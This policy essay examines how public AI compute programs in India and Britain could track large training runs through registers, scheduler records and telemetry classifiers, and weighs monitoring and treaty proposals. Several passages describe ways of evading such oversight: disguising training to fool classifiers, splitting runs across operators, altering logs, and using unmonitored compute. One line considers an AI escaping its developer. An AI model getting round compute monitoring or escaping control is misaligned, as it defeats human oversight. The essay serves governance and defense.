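IndiaAI publishes a register with columns for each applicant's name and organization, the type and number of chips, the provider, the subsidy and the length of the project. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* gives the total subsidy as about ₹13.3 billion. At the average price, that would pay for about 114 million GPU-hours, more than Isambard-AI can supply in two years. The total number of hours should be larger, since users normally pay part of the cost.

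Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that the government chose in April 2025 to build an Indian language model, reportedly received one of the largest grants, 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% utilization these chips would deliver:

4,096 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

That is two and a half times the European threshold and more than ten times Britain's largest open award. Sarvam's models may still be below the threshold, since final training runs use only part of a developer's compute. But the grant shows that a subsidy scheme that owns no supercomputer can give one developer enough compute for a very large run.

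### Adding up one user's hours

IndiaAI could total a user's hours across providers quite easily. It approves every project through one portal, knows which company will supply the chips, and pays subsidies based on use. A company such as Yotta can total hours only for its own customers.

The portal's published procedure doesn't include a total of each user's hours. The committee reviews requests for 5,000 GPU-hours or more, but the procedure doesn't explain what happens when the same person submits several smaller ones. IndiaAI lists "regular audits" and restrictions on internet addresses among its security measures, but doesn't specify what the auditors check. Nobody seems to add up a user's hours routinely for safety purposes, although the subsidy accounts must come close to doing so.

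Even a careful total would have gaps. A research team might apply once through its university and again through a start-up, or buy more time at full price from a provider outside the scheme. Linking the names on applications would close the first gap, and India's verified identities should help. To close the second, administrators would need to ask applicants about other sources of compute or get reports from the private companies.

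### More users, but not necessarily more sites

| Question | Britain's AIRR | IndiaAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who is using the machine? | Named team members with official e-mail addresses, and financial details for companies | Users with a government-verified identity and proof of eligibility |
| How much are they using? | Usage on both machines, which the portal can combine | Approved hours and subsidized use at IndiaAI, with full records at each company |
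| For what? | A plan that staff or reviewers have read | A plan, which a committee reviews for larger requests |
| What came out? | Expected outputs, stated in advance | Expected impact, stated in advance |
| Who is told, and when? | UKRI and BIST, before the project starts | IndiaAI before the project starts, and the public through the register |

Both designs answer the first three questions reasonably well. Britain can better see how its machines are used, because publicly funded operators run them and can examine an unusual job without asking a private company for help. India can probably better see who the users are. Neither design requires users to tell a safety authority what a finished model can do. India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025 as part of the same mission, so notifying the institute of a large grant should be easy.

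In Britain, 43 universities had carried out 414 projects on the AIRR by the time of its first official evaluation. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that consultants judged the AIRR's launch a success but warned that demand was beginning to strain capacity. All those projects ran at two sites, so an overseer would need to ask only two operators for usage records, however many projects they hosted.

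India's case is less obvious because its users are spread over several companies. But bidders had already installed 77% of the chips in the first offer (14,461 of 18,693), so most of the machines would have existed without the program, and their owners would have rented them to customers the government didn't know. The subsidy put some of those customers on a central list. An overseer can start there and ask a company for its records only when a large project needs checking.

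Davies and Vipra describe another Indian initiative, Open Cloud Compute, as a network of smaller facilities. A program like this, which pays for new machines in many places, could add many new operators, and that would make a central list essential.

Oversight through a public program also covers only that program's users. Salmon reports a consultants' survey in which almost half of British compute users relied on local or private clusters. The consultants estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced computing, but they also put total demand at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year, which suggests a far smaller share. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million hours a year, around 0.1% of that total. The 15% figure may be higher because the survey probably included too many users of national facilities. On either estimate, strict rules for the AIRR would not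 apply to most British computing, and overly burdensome ones could push researchers back to campus machines that no central office oversees.

Britain is moving toward India's design. In July 2026 the *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in credits with approved cloud providers. At $2 per H100-hour, the full amount would buy roughly 265,000 hours, or about 4 × 10^23 operations. Companies applied for this pilot on a separate form. If the planned AIRR Cloud service also keeps separate records, a company could combine cloud credits with time on Isambard-AI without either provider knowing the total. BIST could prevent this by recording both awards in AIRRPortal under the same company name.

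## What the operator of a shared computer can see

An application form shows what a research team plans to do with a public machine, but finding out what the team then does requires the computing center's records. Centers keep these records to share the machine fairly and charge computing time to the right project, but they can also show who ran a job, how much computing it used and, fairly reliably, whether it was training an AI model. They are much weaker evidence of what the model was for.

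### What a job record contains

Users of a shared computer submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that queues requests and assigns chips as they become free. For each job, the scheduler records the user's account, the project whose computing allocation is used, the chips assigned, and the start and end times. Monitoring software also collects readings from the chips and the network, which help staff find broken parts and wasteful jobs.

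| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and project | Whose login started the job, and whose allocation pays for it | Whether that person was really using the login |
| Chips and hours | The most computing the job can have done | How much it actually did |
| Chip activity and memory | Whether the chips were busy, and roughly how large a model could fit | What the model is for |
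| Power | How hard the chips were working, and any regular rhythm | The number of operations, since power doesn't rise in step with speed |
| Traffic between chips | Which chips were working together | What they exchanged |
| Traffic with the outside | Whether machines elsewhere took part, or large files left | What the files contained |

Chips and hours give a firm upper limit. If a project uses 256 H100-class chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, then at peak 16-bit speed it can perform at most:

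256 × 10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 6.7 × 10^23 operations

Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical compute budget. They note that users can fake many personal details but can hardly alter the record of the chips they occupied. Measurements from the chips give a closer estimate, but the standard utilization reading on an Nvidia chip shows only the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all, so it can be 100% during a run that achieves 40% of peak speed. Chips also have counters for individual operations, but reading them can slow jobs down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a scheme that read them with a debugging tool and made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

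Memory use gives a rough idea of a model's size. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. Training it usually takes about eight times as much memory, because the chips also have to store how each parameter is changing.

### Telling kinds of work apart

Training repeats a recognizable cycle: the chips process a batch of examples, work backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, and then update the parameters. Inference has no backward pass or update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips training a model together must also share their results, while chips answering different users' questions have little to share. Thousands of chips can also start or stop at once during training. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, this made the data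 center's power use swing by tens of megawatts in an instant.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) examined how much can be learned from the ordinary records of a research machine. They labelled 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster, each training one of 26 types of neural network, and tested whether software could identify the type from 60 seconds of readings of chip activity, memory, temperature and power. The best program was right 93% of the time using readings from the middle of a job but 83% using the first minute, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data similarly.

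These figures may overstate how well the software works. The researchers appear to have divided the data by chip rather than by job, so the software may have been tested on data from one chip after learning from another chip in the same job. All the labelled jobs were AI training, so the study doesn't show whether software can tell training from other work, such as a weather simulation.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could detect AI training from nine standard chip readings, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including 867 of AI training and 352 of inference. The others included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The classifier correctly judged whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time. It mistook about 3% of the other work for training.

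A classifier that learned from only one type of consumer chip often did worse than a coin toss on data center chips. One that learned from eight types was almost always right about a ninth type, so a center would want examples from varied hardware. Accuracy also fell when the researchers disguised training as other work, to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises the classifier hadn't seen before.

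Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured only the power supply of a single H200, a later version of the H100. A probe around the cable took 10 million samples a second. From 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, their software separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power monitoring alone can't separate AI training from climate or molecular simulations. The two papers probably differ because a detailed recording of one chip contains far more information than readings from a building's electricity meter. Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording included a complete parameter update, which a five-second sample of a very large run might miss.

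Software can therefore distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, at least on the one to eight chips in these experiments. The evidence that it can tell one large training run from many small ones is weaker. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for a dominant run among smaller ones using a whole data center's power use, but it relies on simulated data for lack of real measurements.

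Staff at a computing center can tell how its chips are being used more easily than someone reading a meter outside. The center's scheduler shows whether 1,000 chips belong to one job or to 250 teams, and the traffic between the chips can confirm it. But staff may not realize that fifty separate jobs all contribute to one model.

Heim and colleagues doubt that laboratory accuracy would carry over to everyday use. Researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of hardware, and even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If Rahman and Tajdari's 3% rate applied to whole jobs, a center that ran 10,000 non-training jobs a month would get about 300 false alarms. The classifier would also correctly flag a lot of student coursework, because training models is a common use of research machines. It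 makes more sense to use chip-hours first to find the few projects large enough to matter, and then run a classifier only on those.

### A researcher who mined bitcoin

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014) describes a researcher who used over $150,000 worth of publicly funded computing at two universities to mine bitcoin (earn it by solving computational puzzles). The coins were worth $8,000–10,000.

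The office's *Closeout Memorandum* describes how the case was discovered. One weekend, staff at one of the centers noticed that the researcher's account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. They suspected that someone had stolen the account, so they cut the connection and asked about it. The researcher said that the jobs were part of a research project, but the center later determined that they were mining bitcoin. It alerted the other NSF-funded centers, and one of them found mining under the same account. The researcher's university then found that its machines had been mining Litecoin, another cryptocurrency.

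The inspector general didn't say how long the mining had lasted. Investigators found too little evidence of unauthorized access to justify a prosecution. NSF suspended the researcher from federal funding, and the case ended with a voluntary exclusion and community service.

The researcher was discovered through an unusual connection, and apparently not through the amount of computing used. The misuse was a serious cost for a public program but would be far too small to interest an AI regulator. At $2 per H100-hour, $150,000 now buys about 10^23 operations, or 1% of the European threshold. The center could disprove the researcher's explanation because mining has little in common with most research. Disproving it would have been much harder if the researcher had been training a different AI model from the one in the proposal.

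Staff can also notice a problem without understanding it. *Malware incident* (Pooyan, 2024), a log entry from a university laboratory, reports that its writer noticed a server's high processor use and at first treated it as a memory problem. The cause was mining software, which ran for about two days.

### The intrusions of 2020

The bitcoin researcher had a valid account, but the people who broke into European supercomputers logged in to other people's accounts with stolen credentials, including keys (files that let a user log in without typing a password). *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (Buchmüller, 2020) reports that they compromised many centers between November 2019 and March 2020. The attack became widely known only in mid-May, so some intrusions had probably gone unnoticed for two to six months. On most of the machines, the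 intruders installed a back door that gave them full control. They also searched users' files for other computers they could reach.

Centers learned about the attack largely from one another's warnings. The manufacturer of ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, found traces on it of a program that another site had warned the company about (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*). The warning came from the Jülich center in Germany and passed through the manufacturer's German and British offices, according to Davenport (2026) in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*. Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, where staff took their machine offline on May 13 and dated the start of the attack on it to May 3.

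The intruders stole login credentials, but it is unclear what else they took or wanted. EGI (2020), a European federation of research computing centers, said some of the affected facilities had cryptocurrency mining malware. Infosecurity Magazine reported that EGI's security team had described two such incidents, which may be related. The University of Edinburgh said the ARCHER break-in had nothing to do with mining, according to DIGIT, a Scottish technology site. Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage. At Bath, there was no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything.

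In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the director of a center near Munich that was also attacked called mining an unproven hypothesis. The director said the center would notice at once if power use suddenly rose or a large amount of data left without prior arrangement. The point about data is convincing, but the one about power is less so, because a busy supercomputer draws a lot of power whatever it is running. ARCHER had been 88% in use in the quarter before the attack was discovered. On a machine that busy, an intruder's job would mostly replace someone else's, so power use might not rise much.

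For anyone overseeing AI, the stolen credentials are more worrying than the mining. The job records would have attributed the intruders' work to the researchers whose keys they had taken. The intruders may also have been able to change those records, because Bath received a warning about a file that was probably a tool for altering logs. Someone with full control of a machine could presumably also copy any model stored on it, and that risk becomes more serious as public machines train more capable models.

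### Training spread over several operators

Three institutions held records in the bitcoin case, and nobody connected the records until one institution issued an alert. A growing form of AI training is designed to use many operators.

Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips exchange results at every step. In decentralized training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally sends the others a compressed summary of its changes, so an internet connection is enough. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned mentions Google's DiPaCo as an early example of research on distributed training.

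INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect released in late 2024, has 10 billion parameters and saw 1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, that is 6 × 10^22 operations. Thirty compute providers on three continents contributed machines. In 2025 the company used a similar network for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, but it only added reinforcement learning to an existing open-weight model. The developers of Covenant-72B called it the largest run of this kind when they published it in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and saw about 1.1 trillion tokens:

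6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

That is about eight times the compute used for INTELLECT-1, but only a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one. Larger decentralized runs may have followed, but this one was far from the frontier. Vista, the Texas machine, could do the same work in about three weeks, and training Apertus took roughly 13 times as much compute on a single public supercomputer in Switzerland. For now, one large allocation is more likely to produce a powerful model than a network of volunteers.

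No single operator sees the whole of such a run. If INTELLECT-1's thirty providers contributed equally, each supplied about 2 × 10^21 operations, which a team with four A100s could manage. Each provider could see an account, some busy chips and regular traffic with machines elsewhere. Heim and colleagues point out that this traffic can indicate that outside machines are taking part, but it doesn't show how many there are or how much they contribute.

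A compute threshold that applies to the developer can still work if someone is clearly in charge. The groups behind INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both published the model's size and the number of training tokens, which are enough to estimate the training compute. A rule about large clusters may not work. Harned notes that Executive Order 14110's reporting duty for computing clusters covered only machines in a single data center, a condition that California's SB 1047 left out.

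Measuring how fast a project computes helps in the simpler case where it starts on one machine and finishes on another. Each operator's total may stay below a threshold, but Heim and colleagues suggest that each could notice that the project was computing fast enough to reach it. Measuring speed doesn't help with thirty small contributions, because each one is also slow.

### What monitoring costs researchers

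The readings contain no code, data or model parameters, so Rahman and Tajdari describe them as privacy-preserving, but people can still infer a good deal from them. At MIT, a minute of similar readings was usually enough to identify the type of neural network, though only from a list of known types. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical measurements to recover the design and parameters of models, and even users' text. Detailed records need more protection than a project's total chip-hours because a rival team could use them to learn something about unpublished work. Still, MIT was able to publish over two terabytes of logs after removing or disguising users' identities.

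Research centers also make promises about what they do with logs. The National Research Platform's *Acceptable Use Policy*, a draft for a shared American network of research machines, allows logs to be used for administrative, operational, accounting, monitoring and security purposes. The platform may disclose information to cooperating organizations only for these purposes and only as necessary. Users can't have their records deleted early. A routine report to an AI safety authority might count as "security", but a researcher who agreed to these terms could reasonably object that "security" meant protecting the computers. The platform would do better to mention such reports in the policy.

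Academic freedom is also a concern. Good research often departs from its original plan, and a project that studies how AI systems write malware may look alarming to someone who knows only part of the project. If staff reported every unusual job to a government agency, some researchers would probably choose safer questions. It is hard to say how many, but the risk seems much smaller if reports cover only very large projects and researchers can explain their work first.

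Enforcement can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. In the bitcoin case, both centers froze the accounts of the researcher's entire group. After the 2020 intrusions, LRZ planned to allow access only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) brought its machines back in mid-June but stopped accepting login keys, which cut them off from automated research processes, according to KIT (2020). By August it had introduced one-time codes and could allow the keys again. In Britain, staff took the original Isambard offline although they had found no evidence that intruders had accessed it, as HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record.

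Small centers have few people to do any of this. Bath's machine had 400 users, and the university had no plan for a security incident on it. The manager was on paternity leave when the warning arrived, so a professor, a system administrator, a software engineer and the university's security manager formed a team and worked late several nights. They found that the e-mail system was marking messages about the incident as spam. The machine returned to service on May 22, nine days after it went offline. ARCHER had more staff, but it had to close 2,686 user queries in May, up from 330 in April, mostly because every user needed a new password and key.

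Davenport counts about 40 centers like Bath's in Britain, compared with about six regional ones and one national one. Watching them all for large AI training runs would cost a lot and find very little. Even MIT's cluster, with 448 chips from two generations before the H100, would need about 14 years at 40% utilization to reach the European threshold. Any center can total chip-hours by project, but a classifier also requires someone to investigate what it flags, and Bath would have had to take that person away from helping researchers.

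## Proposals to watch every large cluster, and proposals to stop relying on concentration

Looking for large training runs on small university machines makes little sense as long as dangerous models need thousands of chips. Some researchers want international rules that rely on this need for chips while it lasts. Others doubt it will last, or object to oversight that works only if a few companies hold most of the compute.

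### Five to ten companies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) makes one of the fullest arguments for relying on concentration to oversee AI. Only the biggest technology companies and their partners can pay for the largest training runs, so international oversight can focus on five to ten of them. Even fewer firms make the hardware. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

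Belfield starts from the 10^26 threshold and adds duties in stages. Developers would first notify their government before a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized usage reports and could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A slow answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared run, but it would not show the auditor what the chip is computing.

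An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check that countries enforce these rules. Only countries that enforced them could import the most advanced chips. A university far below the 10^26 threshold would have no duties of its own, but its supply of new chips would depend on its government's compliance. The agency would also promote research and share access to AI, so it would have to both spread the technology and police it.

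The argument assumes that the cost of the largest training runs will keep rising. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the compute used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030. Solstice, the largest public machine that the US Energy Department has announced, would take about 70 years to complete such a run. If the forecast is right and the danger still comes from frontier models, public computing programs will hardly matter to this kind of oversight. Belfield acknowledges that the argument becomes much weaker if algorithms improve significantly or distributed training advances.

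### Limits low enough to reach a university

Belfield wants to supervise AI development, while other proposals would stop part of it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban developing AI systems with more compute than the parties agree to allow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would postpone AI that far exceeds human abilities, possibly for decades, until someone can build it safely.

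MIRI suggests a limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger clusters would have to be in declared, monitored facilities, and nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s deliver:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

The limit of 16 H100s seems absurdly low unless algorithms keep improving. Those chips would take about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. After three years of sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, though, they could reproduce in a little over two years a result that first took that many operations. The draft also restricts some AI research, because further gains would soon make even this limit too high.

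A typical academic with four GPUs could still work as before, but many university computing centers could not. Sixteen H100s are roughly equal to 50 A100s. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 440 A100s in Delta, at the University of Illinois, and 752 in Berzelius, at Linköping University in Sweden. The ban on training would also have ruled out two of the European models trained on public machines, ALIA-40B and Apertus, but not BLOOM.

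The monitored sites might not be able to operate at first. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking what data centers do are not ready. A treaty today would probably mean shutting the data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Unless the treaty made exceptions, a public supercomputer that trains AI and forecasts the weather on the same chips would have to stop doing both.

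### Plan A: spread the compute and watch all of it

The best-known recent plan is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Plan A combines this wider access with much closer monitoring.

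Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how the monitoring would work. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Any data center that trained AI would have to publish the size of its training runs and prove that it was running the code it claimed. Eventually, software in the chips would let either the United States or China stop them at any time.

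The blog distinguishes AI chips from the ones in phones and laptops but gives no minimum number of chips, so a university with a single server of eight H100s would apparently have to register and keep the server somewhere that could pass a security inspection. Astral Codex Ten compares the rules with those for pharmacies that handle addictive medicines, which add little to prices but cause doctors and patients a great deal of trouble. A physics department, unlike Google, probably couldn't hire people to deal with the trouble.

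Plan A also bans the training of new open-weight models after 2030. If this applied to universities, it would end projects like BLOOM and Apertus, which set out to produce models people could download. Public researchers would get other developers' methods instead, and middle powers would receive a share of compute for joining. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute.

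Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mainly from the size of data centers and chip makers' records. The remaining 1.5% would be 240,000 of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. Someone who gathered these chips in one place without being noticed could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

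Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects to spreading so much compute. Plan A warns of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. It estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times faster. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 in the scenario, so if the agreement collapsed then, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. More companies and countries could also start one.

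Plan A proposes placing American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side can destroy the other's. Forethought asks where Europe's would go once Europe had caught up. The European Union might object to such an arrangement, since it is paying for gigafactories partly to gain independence. Forethought leans toward pausing hardware growth instead and letting software improve slowly. That would stop Britain and the Union from building most of the public machines they have planned.

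In another variant, the United States and China would run one site together. *5 Plan A scenarios* points out that inspectors would then have a single place to monitor. Universities would presumably have to apply for time there to train anything large.

### Audits of the companies themselves

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Plan A co-authors Dean and Larsen (2026), proposes a policy that governments could start sooner. AI companies would log all the compute they use and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check. Companies would then move compute from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

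A university would have no duties under a scheme limited to leading companies, but its machines could become a loophole. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company can get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they are not using outside compute to get around limits. An employee who also held a university post could run experiments on a public allocation, and the company's auditor would not see them unless the public program shared its records.

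| Proposal | What it covers | Small university cluster | Large public machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Runs above 10^26, and the largest data centers | No duties | Usage reports, if it is among the largest |
| MIRI's draft | Clusters above 16 H100s; no training above 10^24 | No duties below about 50 A100s | Monitoring, and no more models like Apertus |
| Plan A | AI chips, with no stated minimum | Registration and inspection | The same, plus published training runs and remote shutdown |
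| Dean and Larsen | All compute used by the companies covered | No duties | No duties, but a possible loophole |

### What cheaper training does to these plans

Plan A can make algorithms public only because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. When Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, the LessWrong user backslashN concluded that unmonitored compute might already be close to dangerous. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, thought the disclosure would make secret projects easier than Plan A had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

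In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Suppose that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, took 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that methods developed since then cut the compute needed to about a third, so matching Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations, and matching its successor would take more. The smaller of these runs would take all of JUPITER's capacity for four months, so nobody could easily hide it in an ordinary research project.

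This reply is convincing for the next year or two. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, one that took 3 × 10^26 operations will take about 8 × 10^24 two years later, or ten days on JUPITER. Monitoring large clusters will keep working only if the abilities people most need to control are always the newest ones, because older abilities that are still dangerous will take much less computation to reproduce.

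People who follow Plan A disagree about how quickly that could happen. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on already having a lot of compute. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a contributor argues that breakthroughs that work far below frontier scale have been rare, and sees no clear reason why Plan A would make them more common.

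Better records could settle part of this disagreement. For each dangerous ability, developers could publish how much compute they used to train the first model that showed it, and researchers could track the least compute any later model needed to match it. If that minimum stayed above 10^25 operations for several years, proposals to watch large clusters would look much stronger. If it fell below 10^24 within two years, the proposals would have to cover ordinary university machines, or their supporters would have to accept that the ability had spread.

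### The case against relying on chokepoints

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather not depend on such controls. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. They think most protection has to come from the places where someone would use AI to do harm. For example, a model that writes an e-mail doesn't have enough information to identify it as part of a fraud, but the recipient's e-mail system and bank have more of what is needed to stop one.

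Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because it is hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper. It can also make society more fragile. If a few companies supply the models that everyone else builds on, one flaw can affect thousands of products at once, and those companies gain power over the economy and over what people may do with AI. They prefer resilience, which includes stronger defenses, more competition, and open models that outsiders can study.

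Plan A's remote shutdown would let two governments stop a dangerous training run, but an attacker who gained control of it might also stop hospitals' computers. The discussion of *AI 2040* also shows how controls can grow. The commenter who feared an efficient algorithm wanted to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make sharing it a serious crime. A defender of Plan A was open to stricter rules if they gained enough political support, but worried that they would restrict speech and make public debate about AI less informed.

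Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments should prepare for the spread of new AI abilities rather than try to stop it, which would take ever more intrusive controls. The first model with a new ability is usually expensive, and cheaper ones follow. Toner calls the time between them an adaptation buffer, and says governments should use it to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software and improving the detection of disease outbreaks.

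The efficiency estimates give a rough idea of how long the buffer is and how much public compute would shorten it:

years of buffer = log(original compute ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly gain)

The table assumes that the first model took 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Later user | Compute available | Buffer at sixfold a year | Buffer at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of JUPITER for 12 days | 10^25 | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
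| Britain's largest open award | 2 × 10^24 | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 16 H100s for a year | 2 × 10^23 | 4.1 years | 8.0 years |
| Four A100s for 18 days, at peak speed | 2 × 10^21 | 6.7 years | 13 years |

A public award that gives a team ten times as much compute brings the date forward by about 15 months at the faster rate. These figures assume the team knows the best methods, so the real buffer is probably longer for a team that trains its own model.

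Most people won't have to train their own model, however. Astral Codex Ten suggested in 2026 that open-weight models could match Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. Anyone who can download such a model doesn't need a research grant to reproduce it. On this view, public compute would seldom shorten the buffer, and restricting it would do little to prevent misuse unless governments also stopped the release of open-weight models.

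### Harms that arrive before the defenses

Some harms may spread faster than anyone can prepare for them. Regulators first authorized COVID-19 vaccines almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. If AI helped someone create several new viruses, a few years' warning would help only if governments had already built the factories and monitoring systems to respond. Hospitals also tend to keep old equipment for years after engineers learn how to make it safer.

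Toner is writing about misuse by people. Loss of control is different because an AI system that escaped from its developer would probably do so at the frontier, before any buffer had begun. Forethought's two-week intelligence explosion would leave almost no time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such rapid change unlikely, since even very capable systems need time to learn from the real world and organizations adopt them slowly. Their main disagreement with Plan A is over how likely such rapid change is, and registering chips can't resolve it.

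Their position therefore depends on whether defenders can usually keep up. One could test this by choosing an ability such as finding software flaws, recording when a leading model first acquires it, and measuring how many hospitals or water companies have fixed the relevant flaws by the time a cheap model has it too. If most have, adaptation looks like a workable policy. If governments repeatedly get two years' warning and most systems remain open to attack, the case for controlling compute in the meantime is stronger, despite its drawbacks.

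Adaptation also needs some oversight of compute. Nobody can use a buffer without knowing it has begun, so governments would still want early reports from the largest developers. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency and incident reporting for similar reasons. These measures don't require the number of developers to stay small, though each additional developer makes an authority more likely to miss the first model with a dangerous ability.

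### A public alternative to the large companies

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 position paper by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, treats the concentration that helps Belfield's regulators as a problem. They use "public AI" to mean that government would own and run some of the technology, including cloud infrastructure, data and models, and would regulate private AI companies somewhat as it regulates utilities.

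They argue that a government that depends on a few contractors pays more, loses its own expertise, and may have to rely on a company that disagrees with its policies. They also want public employees and independent researchers to have the means to build leading models and test their safety. If a model has dangerous and unexpected abilities, they would prefer that public servants discover them first, because public servants are accountable to elected officials.

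Structural separation, one of their proposed regulations, would prevent a company from owning businesses at different stages of the supply chain, such as a cloud service and a model developer. American law once kept railroads apart from the coal companies that relied on them. Separation could also help safety oversight. If Google DeepMind had to rent from an independent cloud company instead of using its parent's machines, it would become a customer like Anthropic, and another firm would hold a record of its chip-hours.

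Another proposal would require compute providers to serve all customers on equal terms, which could make it harder for them to turn away unlicensed developers. Lawmakers could write an exception for unlicensed developers, but a provider with a legal duty to be neutral might still hesitate to cut off a customer on suspicion alone.

### Lockwood's objections

Glenn Lockwood, who has spent a career in high-end supercomputing, disagrees with nearly all of this. Lockwood doubts that government can attract enough AI specialists without competitive pay and a better workplace, and rejects the idea that public ownership would free AI from the influence of wealthy people. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation already use contractors to provide something close to a national AI infrastructure. Lockwood thinks this approach has worked for decades and sees no reason to bring everything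 into government.

The most serious objection is about scale. Lockwood thinks it is unworkable for government to compete directly with the largest AI companies, even for safety research. Solstice would have the equivalent of about 225,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Anthropic's disclosure weakens this objection slightly, but a government would need much more than the compute for one final run, and the companies would probably have moved on to newer models by the time it finished.

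Much safety research, such as testing open-weight models, doesn't require a government to keep up with OpenAI. Lockwood is right that researchers need the companies' cooperation to study closed models, which a public supercomputer wouldn't secure. A law requiring companies to give testers access would help more, and Congress could pass one without building a supercomputer.

Lockwood is less persuasive about competition. Sitaraman and Pascal say that AI companies face little of it, and Lockwood replies that start-ups and technology giants are competing over AI as fiercely as any industry ever has. Both can be right, because many developers may compete hard while renting computing power from the same few providers. Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated, so the case for regulating clouds doesn't depend on how hard model developers compete.

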